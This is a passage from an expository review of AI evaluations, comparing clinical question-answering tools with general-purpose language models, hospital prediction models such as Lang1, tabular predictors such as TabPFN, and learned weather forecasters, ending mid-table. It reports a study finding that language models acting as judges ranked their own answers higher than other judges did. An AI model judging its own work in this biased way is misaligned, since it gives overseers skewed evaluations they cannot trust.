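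Vishwanath and colleagues attribute OpenEvidence's low score to poor communication rather than lack of knowledge, since it did worst on clarity (2.84). The raters' comments only partly support this. The journal's *Peer Review File* includes a count of the problems that raters mentioned in notes on low-scoring answers. OpenEvidence received 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised answers, but it also received 12 complaints about missing safety-critical information, compared with two to four for each general-purpose model. These counts are only suggestive, because the notes were optional and the researchers categorised them afterwards.

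The second study is Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, a preprint from later that month. It used Real-POCQi, a set of 620 queries that doctors had sent to OpenEvidence. The 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to questions from their own specialty. On each of five qualities, they chose the better answer or called the two about equal. The general-purpose models were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study did not include UpToDate.

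The main measure was the win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, for example, the doctors preferred OpenEvidence in 45.0% of its comparisons with GPT-5.5, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7% and called the rest ties, a win difference of about 30 points. The table gives OpenEvidence's average win difference against all three models.

| Quality | Main test, text only | With citations shown | HealthBench questions |
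|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24.7 | 35.7 | 14.1 |
| Clinical utility | 29.6 | 46.2 | 24.7 |
| Source quality | 38.8 | 59.3 | 27.6 |
| Completeness | 30.9 | 51.6 | 18.8 |
| Verifiability | 26.2 | 59.7 | 25.3 |

OpenEvidence led on every measure, by 25 to 39 points in the main test. These leads are based on which answers doctors judged better, so a 25-point lead does not mean that 25% more of its answers were correct. In many of its wins, the doctor found its answer only somewhat better. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" as a win, its accuracy lead fell to 9.6 points.

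### Explaining the reversal

The designs differed in almost every respect:

| | Vishwanath and colleagues, third stage | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of queries | NYU Langone's internal GPT | OpenEvidence |
| Number of queries | 100 | 620 |
| Raters | 12, not known to be matched by specialty | 149, matched by specialty |
| Task | score each answer from 1 to 4 | compare two answers |
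| Qualities rated only here | safety, clarity | clinical utility, source quality, verifiability |
| Access to clinical tools | typed into a browser | programming interface (API) |

Each group took its queries from people who were already using one of the competing products. Doctors learn what a tool does well and bring it suitable questions, so each set of queries probably favoured the product it came from. Oermann told Palmer that the NYU queries were short and the OpenEvidence ones far longer. But length may not be the important difference, since the 20 randomly chosen examples in the preprint are each a sentence or less.

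The HealthBench results suggest that the origin of the queries does not fully explain why the two studies disagree. HealthBench questions came from neither group's users. OpenEvidence lost heavily on them in the first study, but it also won by 14 to 28 points on the 187 HealthBench questions that the second study included as a check.

One reason could be that the graders were biased. In the first study, the three AI judges were the same three general-purpose models that were competing, so each helped judge its own answers, while the clinical tools did not. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. They had eight models answer the Real-POCQi questions and rank all eight answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, even though the names were hidden. Giving the judges scoring criteria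 did not remove the bias.

However, self-preference alone may not explain a gap of 25 points. Feng and colleagues also had their three general-purpose models judge the same pairs of answers as the doctors. The models generally agreed with the doctors on which system was best, though they ranked the lower places differently and GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers especially strongly.

The age of the answers could matter as much. For MedQA and HealthBench, Vishwanath and colleagues collected the clinical tools' answers between September and November 2025 but tested the general-purpose models in February 2026. OpenEvidence then had up to nine months to improve before the second study, in June. This problem does not affect the most important stage, the 100 real queries, because the researchers tested all the systems on them in February.

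Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average in the first study but did worse than OpenEvidence in the second. Changes in the general-purpose models therefore can't explain the whole reversal, but changes in OpenEvidence might. OpenEvidence's version from 15 June 2026 has no version number, so it is hard to tell what had changed since February.

The method of access may also have put the clinical tools at a disadvantage. One peer reviewer objected that a website can add hidden instructions or shorten answers, while the general-purpose models ran through APIs. The authors replied that the clinical tools had no public API. They also declined to give all the answers the same length and format, because presentation is part of what a clinician gets. That is reasonable for comparing products, but it makes the study less informative about the underlying models. The 2026 version of a later safety study,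 *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), found that clinical products scored lower when researchers typed in the questions by hand than when they used an API. This was true wherever both results were available, although the two sets of tests took place at slightly different times.

The choice of which qualities to rate helped a different side in each study. Only the first study rated clarity, which was OpenEvidence's worst quality there, and only the second rated source quality, which was its best. But OpenEvidence also won on accuracy and completeness in the second study, after losing on almost the same two qualities in the first.

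The length of the answers also affected the results. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Its win difference on accuracy was −23 points when its answer was shorter and +2 when it was longer, so an instruction to write more might have helped it. OpenEvidence still led by 17 points on accuracy when its answer was shorter, so length alone does not explain its wins.

Feng and colleagues argue that their raters were better qualified, since a cardiologist is more likely than a surgeon to notice a wrong heart-drug dose. Matching raters to the specialty of the question probably does make the accuracy ratings more accurate, but it may make the usefulness ratings less realistic. The *JAMA* study found that 35% to 88% of doctors' questions to OpenEvidence, depending on the doctor's specialty, were about other specialties. A specialist may find an answer useful that a family doctor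 finds hard to apply.

The matched raters took a median of 127 seconds per comparison, which is enough to form an opinion of two answers but not to verify them. The company invited 12,000 physicians, but only 1.2% completed the survey. Those with OpenEvidence accounts were somewhat more likely to take part, and they gave OpenEvidence a larger lead on accuracy (33.8 points, compared with 22.6 among the others). OpenEvidence still led among doctors without accounts, which suggests that familiarity explains only part of the result.

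### The dispute over the studies

OpenEvidence publicly attacked the *Nature Medicine* study and wrote to the journal to demand a retraction and an apology, according to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026). Its founder, Daniel Nadler, objected mainly to contamination. He told Palmer that the general-purpose models had been trained on the test questions and answers, while his company had chosen not to train on them.

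The peer reviewers had already raised this about the first version of the study, which had only the MedQA and HealthBench stages, both with public questions. One reviewer also called the evaluation circular, because an OpenAI model was the only judge on OpenAI's own benchmark and another OpenAI model was among the top performers. In response, the authors added the 100 private queries and replaced the single judge with a panel. After a second round of review, they agreed to treat the doctors' ratings as the main evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

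No model could have memorised the private queries, and the general-purpose models still came out ahead, which is a good answer to the charge of contamination. But keeping the queries private meant that outsiders could not reproduce the sample, as Wolters Kluwer complained. The company also said the study had no rigorous clinical reference standard. That criticism applies equally to Feng and colleagues, who also relied on doctors' opinions, although they published all their questions, answers and ratings.

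Both studies also raise questions about possible conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence alleged that the NYU researchers had asked for its API to build a competing product, and that their paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. The timing is less suspicious than the company suggested, because the researchers began collecting answers in September 2025 and submitted the paper that December. Oermann said they had disclosed their interests as the hospital and journal required. Some of the same researchers have argued in favour of specialised models for hospital predictions, using their own model, Lang1.

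OpenEvidence was much more closely involved in the second study. It approached the researchers three days after the *Nature Medicine* paper came out. It then supplied the questions, helped to plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company, and they fixed the statistical analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. These precautions protect the analysis, but they can't correct the bias if the questions happen to suit OpenEvidence.

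### A test of severe errors

The NOHARM study is useful here because its own researchers chose the cases and scoring. The cases are 100 real requests for advice that doctors sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants with changed details. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much good or harm each would do. A system could therefore lose points for recommending something dangerous or for leaving out something important.

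OpenEvidence and three other clinical tools gave advice that could lead to severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general-purpose models. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which suggests that many answers were incomplete rather than actively dangerous.

This score rewards thoroughness, so Wu and colleagues also tried prompts that encouraged complete recommendations. These prompts raised the general-purpose models' scores and lowered the clinical tools' scores, but the clinical tools stayed ahead of the four best general-purpose models. Four of the companies provided API access, but the comparison doesn't include UpToDate. The results make it harder to attribute OpenEvidence's win in the second June study solely to the company's involvement. They don't show which tools are better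 for everyday questions, since the cases require a management plan rather than a quick fact.

### OpenEvidence's newer models

In September 2026 OpenEvidence released four models of its own. Three are for everyday use, and Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that they are free to US clinicians. Osler answers in under five seconds, Sackett searches for about 30 seconds and may ask the doctor to clarify the question, and Snow takes about five minutes to write a full report on a complex case. The fourth, Darwin, is a research preview that only selected institutions and researchers can use.

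OpenEvidence's Darwin model answered all 660 questions in the company's MedQA test correctly, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. They missed about two, five and six questions respectively, so MedQA can no longer separate the leading systems. Darwin also beat all three on NOHARM and two other benchmarks, including a version of HealthBench for professionals.

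OpenEvidence ran these comparisons itself, and they concern a model that most doctors can't use. It is also odd that the company advertised a MedQA score, because only two months earlier Nadler had told Palmer that it would give researchers API access only if they avoided multiple-choice benchmarks and tests that some models had memorised. OpenEvidence did caution that the benchmarks test a model working alone, whereas in practice a doctor reads the answer and decides what to do.

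### Effects on doctors and patients

How doctors use an AI's answers can change the outcome considerably. As part of the NOHARM study, Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians each write management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The physicians did better when they had AI available, but they still scored below many of the AI systems working alone, often because they left out good advice from the AI. Adding the omitted AI recommendations to each physician's plan would have produced better results than either the physicians or the AI achieved. A small difference in quality between two tools may therefore matter less than whether doctors act on the tools' advice.

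These were written cases, and nobody used the plans to treat patients. The *JAMA* study of 271 million questions measured neither the accuracy of the answers nor their effects on patients. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes.

A randomised trial would be the best test, but it could take years, and the models would be obsolete by then. Oermann suggests following the patients of doctors with and without access to language models. Nadler proposes comparing readmissions, medical errors and deaths at hospitals that ended up with different tools by chance. Such studies would be quicker, but hospitals rarely choose software at random. If the ones that buy a clinical tool also have more staff or healthier patients, their results would look better even if the tool didn't help.

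## Predicting outcomes from hospital records and data tables

Hospitals need to predict what will happen to individual patients, for example to plan beds or to help people who are likely to return soon after going home. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) favours specialised models for this job. It describes Lang1, a family of language models built for such predictions from NYU Langone's own records. Eric Oermann, who supervised the study, was also the senior author of the *Nature Medicine* study that favoured general-purpose models for doctors' questions.

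### Lang1 and its five tasks

Lang1 comes in three sizes, with 100 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models from scratch on 80 billion tokens of clinical notes and 627 billion tokens of internet text, drawing equally from both sources. The notes cover 11.7 million patients and date from 2003 to 2023.

Researchers tested Lang1 and several general-purpose models on five multiple-choice tasks. In one, a model must predict from the doctor's discharge note whether the patient will return within 30 days. The other four use the admission note: the model must predict whether the patient will die in hospital, how long the stay will last, how heavy the patient's burden of chronic illness is, and whether the insurer will deny the claim. A denial counts even if the insurer pays after an appeal. The test notes date from 2024, after Lang1's training data ended. They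 are also private, so the general-purpose models could not have memorised them.

Without fine-tuning, the models did not do well on four of the five tasks, where AUROC ranged from 36.6% to 71.7%. Guessing would score 50%, and a lower score means the model tended to rank patients the wrong way round. The exception was predicting death in hospital, where the best score was 94.2%. An admission note describes how ill the patient is, so general medical knowledge is probably enough to pick out the worst cases. Insurance denials depend more on local contracts and paperwork, which web text rarely covers.

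Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on past notes with known outcomes, from about 42,000 notes for insurance denial to 362,000 for readmission. The 1-billion-parameter Lang1 now beat the best untuned model on every task, by 1.66 to 23.66 points. The untuned models included DeepSeek R1, which is 671 times as large. Lang1 also beat two fine-tuned general-purpose models, Llama 3.2 1B and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The paper puts this lead at 3.64 to 6.75 points, but its task-by-task results show smaller gaps to Llama 3.2 1B:

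| AUROC (%) | Lang1-1B, untuned | Lang1-1B, fine-tuned | Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return within 30 days | 48 | 77 | 72 |
| Death in hospital | 56 | 96 | 95 |
| Length of stay | 55 | 77 | 73 |
| Chronic illness | 54 | 90 | 88 |
| Insurance denial | 43 | 87 | 85 |

### Fine-tuning and clinical pretraining

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, which added 22 to 44 points to Lang1's scores. During clinical pretraining, Lang1's reading comprehension improved steadily with more text, but its predictions before fine-tuning stayed near or below chance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word in a note does not teach a model how notes relate to later outcomes.

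Pretraining made fine-tuning work better. On readmission, Lang1 scored 77% with pretraining and fine-tuning, and 7.03 points lower, at about 70%, with fine-tuning alone. Llama 3.2 1B, which was pretrained on 9 trillion tokens of general text, scored 72% after fine-tuning. So general pretraining added roughly two points on this task, and clinical pretraining roughly five more. This is only an estimate, because Llama and Lang1 differ in more than their training text.

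Clinical pretraining mattered much more when a single model handled all five tasks. Lang1 lost at most a point on any task when the researchers fine-tuned it on all of them together, while Llama 3.2 1B got much worse and ended up 9 to 16 points behind Lang1. Lang1 also had a larger advantage when there were few labelled notes. After fine-tuning on New York patients only, it scored 66.4% on predicting readmissions at a Boston hospital, compared with 60.8% for Llama.

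*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) isolates the effect of clinical text better because it compares models with the same architecture. One task was to decide whether a statement follows from a sentence in a patient's notes. T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, got 84.9% right after general pretraining and 87.2% after clinical pretraining. A general model about four times as large got 86.9%. Clinical pretraining therefore raised accuracy about as much as a fourfold increase in size, though this task tests reading rather than prediction.

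The comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model is weaker than it sounds. To save memory, the researchers fine-tuned that model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, but they updated every weight in the smaller models. They also cut each note to 512 tokens for fine-tuning, although discharge notes average about 1,000 words, and this probably hurt models that can use long documents. The study tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, its strongest general-purpose models, only without fine-tuning, and both were far behind the best models of late 2026. A useful next test would be to fully fine-tune a recent large model on the same notes at full length.

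Even so, a specialised model may be the sensible choice for a large hospital. Training the 1-billion-parameter Lang1 took about 30 days on 64 processors and cost roughly $180,000. The hospital can also run it without sending patient records to another company.

### How gradient-boosted trees work

Hospitals also keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each patient and columns for age, blood pressure and test results. Banks and factories keep similar tables for loans and machines. For many years, gradient-boosted trees were the default method for making predictions from such tables.

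Suppose four patients stayed in hospital for 2, 4, 6 and 12 days. The method first predicts the average, 6 days, for everybody, which leaves errors of −4, −2, 0 and +6. It then fits a small decision tree to these errors. If the last two patients came by ambulance and the first two did not, the tree might split on that column. The average error is −3 for the first two patients and +3 for the last two.

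The method adds only part of this correction, so that no single pattern changes the predictions too much. With a learning rate of 0.5, the predictions become 4.5, 4.5, 7.5 and 7.5 days. A second tree then fits the remaining errors. If only the last patient is over 80, a split on age changes the predictions to 3.75, 3.75, 6.75 and 9.75 days. The sum of the squared errors falls from 56 to 29 after the first tree and to 8.75 after the second. Real models repeat this hundreds or thousands of times.

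For a yes-or-no outcome, the method adds up the trees' outputs and converts the total into a probability. It trains each new tree on the gap between the actual outcome, 0 or 1, and the current probability. The "gradient" in the name refers to the direction in which changing the predictions increases the error fastest, and each new tree moves the predictions a small step the opposite way.

Trees suit tables. A split such as "over 80" depends only on the order of the values, so one column can be in years and another in milligrams. Trees can also capture combinations, such as a drug that is dangerous only for patients with weak kidneys, and they can ignore columns that don't help. Their main weakness is that each model is trained from scratch. On a table with a few hundred rows, later trees may fit coincidences, and users often spend hours tuning the number of trees, their depth and the learning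 rate.

### How TabPFN works

TabPFN, a domain foundation model for tables, does most of its learning before it receives the user's data. PFN stands for "prior-data fitted network". *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by TabPFN's developer, Prior Labs, describes a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) trained only on synthetic tables.

To make one of these tables, a program generates a random process that links the columns. For example, the first column might influence the second, and both might determine the outcome, with some noise. The program fills in the rows and hides some of the outcomes, and the network has to predict them from the complete rows. After millions of tables, the network has learned a general procedure for prediction. A user then gives it a real training table and new rows, and it predicts the new rows' outcomes in one pass, without changing its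 weights.

This procedure approximates a standard formula from Bayesian statistics:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,φ) p(φ|D) dφ

Here D is the training table, x is the new row and y is its unknown outcome. Each φ is one process that could have produced the table. The formula averages the processes' predictions for the new row, giving more weight to processes that fit the table well.

For example, suppose only two processes are possible and they are equally likely at first. Under process A, 90% of patients with a certain symptom fall ill. Under process B, 50% do. The training table has three patients with the symptom, and all three fell ill. The chance of this is 0.9³ = 0.729 under A and 0.5³ = 0.125 under B, so the probability of A rises to 0.729/(0.729 + 0.125), or about 85%. The predicted chance that a fourth patient with the symptom falls ill is then 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 84%.

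TabPFN never lists the processes or calculates this average explicitly. But the fourth patient falls ill in about 84% of the synthetic tables that begin with these same three patients, so a network that predicts 84% gets the best average score in training. How well it predicts outcomes in real data depends on how closely the synthetic tables resemble real ones.

TabPFN-3 first encodes each column of a table, representing each value in relation to the others in that column. It then compresses each row into a single list of numbers. Finally, it compares the new rows with the training rows. To predict a category, it averages the training rows' known outcomes, giving the most weight to the rows it has learned to treat as most relevant.

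The first version of TabPFN handled only about 1,000 rows of clean numerical data. The second handled up to 10,000 rows and, according to Prior Labs, was the first foundation model for tables to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks. TabPFN-3 can handle a million rows.

### The TabArena standings

TabArena is a benchmark that compares prediction methods on 51 real datasets. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from September, gives these Elo ratings:

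| Method | Elo | Training time per 1,000 rows (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | 1910 | 2.0 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1.8 |
| TabFM+ | 1823 | 9.2 |
| AutoGluon 1.6, noncommercial version | 1786 | 14.5 |
| AutoGluon 1.6, "extreme" setting | 1737 | 11.6 |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1404 | 417 |
| CatBoost, tuned | 1394 | 1,346 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1352 | 693 |

The bottom three are boosted-tree programs, each combining many tuned models. TabFM+ is based on Google's foundation model for tables, and the "Thinking" version of TabPFN uses extra computation on each prediction. The AutoGluon software automatically fits many kinds of model and combines them.

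TabPFN-3.5 leads AutoGluon's extreme setting by about 130 points, an expected win rate of about 68%. It leads the noncommercial version by 80 points, an expected win rate of about 61%. AutoGluon includes foundation models, so neither figure measures the advantage over conventional methods. TabPFN-3.5's 462-point lead over tuned LightGBM, an expected win rate of about 93%, is a better measure of that advantage.

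The order of TabPFN-3.5 and TabFM+ at the top is less certain. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, and TabFM+ did better on a measure of how much a user could gain by switching to the best method for each dataset. Prior Labs attributes TabFM+'s better result on that measure to two datasets that several methods have almost solved, where tiny differences look large in relative terms.

Prior Labs ran the TabPFN-3.5 test itself and has close ties to the benchmark, since five of TabArena's seven authors contributed to the TabPFN-3.5 report. One of them, Nick Erickson, was also first author on the original AutoGluon paper, so the company knows that competing system well. The benchmark's datasets are public, so others can check the results more easily.

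TabArena mostly tests models on new rows that resemble the training rows, but a hospital has to predict outcomes for next year's patients, and a software company might sell its model to hospitals that contributed no data. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark, includes such cases. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first there overall, but simple, conventional neural networks that have been tuned still lead on data from later periods, data from unseen groups and large tables.

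Even some of TabPFN's gains on unseen groups depend on including the column that identifies the group, which BeyondArena normally removes. Prior Labs put it back for TabPFN, which moved TabPFN-3.5 from sixth to first place on grouped data, excluding large tables. The company argues that conventional methods already benefit from the groups during tuning. This is reasonable, but the company tried the column only with the default versions of those methods, so the tuned versions might have gained from it too.

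Boosted trees also remain faster to run once trained. CatBoost with default settings predicts 1,000 rows in 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.44 seconds for TabPFN-3.5. A bank that scores millions of payments a day may care more about speed than about a small gain in accuracy.

### Language models as direct predictors

TabPFN's success does not extend to chatbots that receive a table as text. *TOPBENCH* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 779 questions that require predictions from past records, such as the likely insurance bill of a 51-year-old man with a given weight and region. On questions about a single outcome, GPT-5.2 scored 0.55 and Gemini 3 Flash 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. A system that chose among boosted trees, TabPFN and similar methods scored 0.76.

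That system had an advantage because the researchers told it which column to predict and gave it the new case in the right format, while the language models had to work this out from the question. But when Ji and colleagues gave them the target column and a description of the data, GPT-5.2 rose only to 0.59 and Gemini to 0.66. Understanding the question was therefore not the main difficulty, at least for Gemini. Two smaller language models specialised in questions about tables did even worse, at 0.38 and 0.27. They had been trained mainly to look up facts and do simple calculations.

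A general-purpose model can fail at predicting outcomes from hospital records by giving almost every patient the same answer. In *ReMedi* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted deaths with 49.3% accuracy, identifying 99.6% of the positive cases but fewer than 1% of the negative ones. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy on deaths to 68.0% but lowered its accuracy on readmissions from 62.8% to 50.3%.

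Language models are most useful when there are hardly any past cases to learn from. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reports that they have an advantage when labelled data are extremely scarce, but that boosted trees cost much less to run and overtake them as data accumulate. Column names also help language models, which can use the meaning of "smoker" to estimate its effect on a medical bill without seeing a single example. *PHBench* (2026) removed this kind of help by testing whether models could predict which start-ups would raise a major round of funding from only anonymised numbers about their product launches. Boosted trees did substantially better than zero-shot language models. A fairer test of language models' practical ability would include the product descriptions, which an investor would read.

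Contamination makes some of the more favourable results hard to trust. Tabula-8B, a language model fine-tuned on tables, seemed to beat XGBoost and TabPFN by 5 to 15 points, but *The Illusion of Replacement* cites later work that found test data in Tabula-8B's training set. In the same work, Tabula-8B's base model reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average classification accuracy after being fine-tuned to follow instructions, without being shown any tables. Much of Tabula-8B's skill may therefore have had little to do with learning from tables.

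### Forecasting power outages

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Forced Outage Risk Prediction* (Petridis, Obradovic and Kezunovic, September 2026) examines how well language models can predict outages from general knowledge when they have no past cases. The study used six years of outage records from a utility in central Texas. The models had to predict from weather data whether the next 3, 6 or 12 hours would bring an unusually large number of outages, defined as more than five for the 3-hour window. About 5% of the windows counted as high risk.

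The researchers tested the conventional methods, LightGBM and logistic regression, on each year after training them on the other years. Four OpenAI models received the same kind of weather data in a prompt but no examples. The researchers scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the high-risk and low-risk windows. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of real events the model catches). A rule that always predicts low risk would score about 0.49.

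| Macro-F1, with weather forecast | 3 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The conventional methods performed better throughout, but their lead over the best language model shrank from 0.13 at 3 hours to 0.04 at 12 hours. At 12 hours, GPT-4o identified 82% of the high-risk windows, compared with 65% for LightGBM. But only 14% of GPT-4o's alarms were correct, so a utility that relied on it would send out repair crews unnecessarily about six times out of seven.

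The test disadvantaged the language models in two ways. Their prompt described a high-risk window as one with an "unusually large spike" in outages, without giving the number of outages that counted as high for this utility. Their predictions also had to cross a fixed 50% threshold to raise an alarm, so a model that ranked the windows well could still score badly. An AUROC comparison would have revealed this. The four models were also old by September 2026, and the GPT-4.1 models clearly did better than their GPT-4o counterparts, so newer models might narrow the gap.

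Petridis and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. A language model can serve a new area without outage records and can give a reason for each warning, such as heavy rain with strong gusts. They did not test whether these reasons help operators make better decisions.

### Why numerical tables are difficult for language models

Part of the problem is how language models receive numbers. They receive 9.9 and 10.1 as strings of text that have little in common, although the values are close. A language model can learn that they are similar, but it has to do this for every cell. TabPFN-3.5 receives each number as a quantity, along with its rank among the training values in the same column.

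A large table also takes many tokens to write as text. A table with 10,000 patients and 20 columns has 200,000 cells, which would take a million tokens at five tokens per cell. When a table was too long for the prompt, Ji and colleagues kept a random selection of its rows, so the models didn't receive data that a boosted-tree program could have used.

TabPFN is also a transformer that learns from examples in its input, so the architecture itself does not explain why language models do worse. The difference probably comes from training. TabPFN is trained entirely to estimate outcomes from noisy tables, while a language model is trained mostly to continue text, which seldom requires combining 20 weak signals into an accurate probability. *The Illusion of Replacement* cites evidence that language models do poorly at statistical tasks of this kind as the number of columns grows.

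Petridis and colleagues suspect that their language models relied on a few obvious signals, such as wind and rain, and ignored the finer detail. They point out that most of the models gained little from a full weather forecast. This is weak evidence, because logistic regression gained nothing from it at 3 hours, and GPT-4.1 gained as much as LightGBM at 12 hours (0.06).

A model without training examples also has to estimate how common the event is. At NYU Langone, only about 11% of patients returned within 30 days, although a discharge note full of serious diagnoses may suggest that a patient will soon be back. Boosted trees learn such base rates from the table, and Lang1 learned them through fine-tuning. A language model can also avoid most of these difficulties by writing a program that trains a conventional predictor, and the models in Ji and colleagues' study generally did better when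 they took this approach.

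## Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting means predicting numbers from other numbers, and language models have had little success at it. The main competition is between two kinds of specialised forecaster. Physical simulations use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change, while learned weather models are neural networks that find patterns in decades of past weather. Language-model agents work with the forecasts from these systems, for example by turning them into written reports.

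The best-known physical simulation is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture on a supercomputer. Its high-resolution forecast, HRES, uses grid points about 9 km apart. Small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly, so ECMWF also runs an ensemble of 50 forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. If 10 of the 50 predict a storm, its probability is roughly 20%.

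Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) point out in *GraphCast* that physics-based weather simulations improve with more computing power but can't learn directly from large archives of past weather, so experts have to improve the equations and approximations by hand.

### One step of a learned forecast

GraphCast, a machine-learning model from Google DeepMind, represents the weather on a grid of 721 × 1,440 points, about 28 km apart at the equator. Each point has 5 surface variables, such as temperature and rainfall, and 6 other variables at each of 37 heights. That makes 227 numbers per point and about 236 million for the whole globe.

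To forecast from noon, GraphCast receives the grids for 6 am and noon. Its network transfers the numbers to a mesh of 40,962 points spread evenly over the globe, passes information between near and distant points through 16 layers, and transfers the result back to the grid as a predicted change in each variable. GraphCast adds these changes to the noon values to get the weather at 6 pm, then uses the noon grid and its 6 pm prediction to forecast midnight. Forty steps give a 10-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, whereas HRES takes around an hour.

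Each GraphCast step starts from the previous prediction, so errors can build up. Google DeepMind therefore trained the model on chains of up to 12 steps, or three days. The training data were 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining old observations with a version of the IFS.

GraphCast was trained to minimise squared error, which favours averages. If a town is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C, a forecast of 39°C has the lowest expected squared error, even though 39°C is unlikely. GraphCast's forecasts therefore become blurry several days ahead.

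GenCast, a later Google DeepMind model (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), avoids this by producing an ensemble of forecasts. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually refines it into one possible state of the weather 12 hours ahead. Different noise gives a different forecast, so one run might predict 36°C for the town and another 42°C.

Most learned models still depend on physical simulation for their starting conditions. ECMWF estimates the current weather by combining new observations with a short IFS forecast, and calls the result an analysis. According to Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan in ECMWF's newsletter, the vast majority of learned systems use ERA5 and the IFS analysis for training and to start their forecasts. A learned model that forecasts more accurately than the IFS therefore replaces only part of it.

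### Results against the IFS

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is, up to 10 days). GraphCast was significantly more accurate on 90% of them. Its error was 7% to 14% lower on a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns about 5 km up. Most of the cases where it did worse than HRES were in the stratosphere, which had little weight in its training.

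Lam and colleagues tested the objection that blurring lowers GraphCast's squared error. They blurred both models' forecasts by whatever amount gave the lowest error, and GraphCast still had the lower error on 88% of the combinations.

Price and colleagues compared GenCast with the IFS ensemble using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome, minus half the average distance between the forecasts. Lower scores are better. If a two-forecast ensemble predicts 36°C and 42°C and the temperature reaches 42°C, both averages are 3 (the second includes each forecast's zero distance from itself), so the score is 1.5. A single forecast of 39°C would score 3. GenCast scored significantly better than the IFS ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable and lead time, up to 15 days ahead. Its largest gains, often 10%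 to 30%, were mostly for surface variables in the first three to five days.

ECMWF has built its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). Lang and Magnusson report in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that its ensemble version beat the IFS ensemble by up to 25% in forecasting conditions above the surface. It also predicted temperature at weather stations more accurately at every lead time. The IFS was better at predicting wind near the ground, which matters for storm warnings, and temperature at the 100 hPa level, roughly 16 km up.

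### Forecasting services in 2026

AIFS became an official ECMWF service on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). ECMWF still runs the IFS, and it upgraded both models on 12 May 2026. ECMWF (2026) reports that the new AIFS also forecasts waves and snow cover, and does so better than the new IFS. The German, Canadian and US weather services have their own machine-learned models.

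The May upgrade also showed how closely learned models depend on the IFS. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that errors in surface temperature rose by up to 20% when ECMWF fed the new IFS analysis to the old AIFS. ECMWF fixed most of the problem by fine-tuning AIFS on trial data from the new IFS version.

*Farewell to the external AI models* (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026) reports that GraphCast and Aurora, a Microsoft model, also got worse. Two older models, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and NVIDIA's FourCastNet, were hardly affected, because nobody had fine-tuned them on recent IFS data. Fine-tuning had made the other models more accurate but more sensitive to changes in the IFS. ECMWF stopped running all four external models that month, partly because newer ones had overtaken them.

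### Aurora and generality within one domain

Aurora is a domain foundation model, like TabPFN for tables. In *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) pretrained it to predict conditions six hours ahead, using more than a million hours of data, including weather forecasts, reconstructions of past weather and climate simulations. They then fine-tuned it for separate tasks and compared each version with the systems that forecasting services were using.

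| Task | Operational system | Forecast length | Targets where Aurora did as well or better |
|---|---|---|---|
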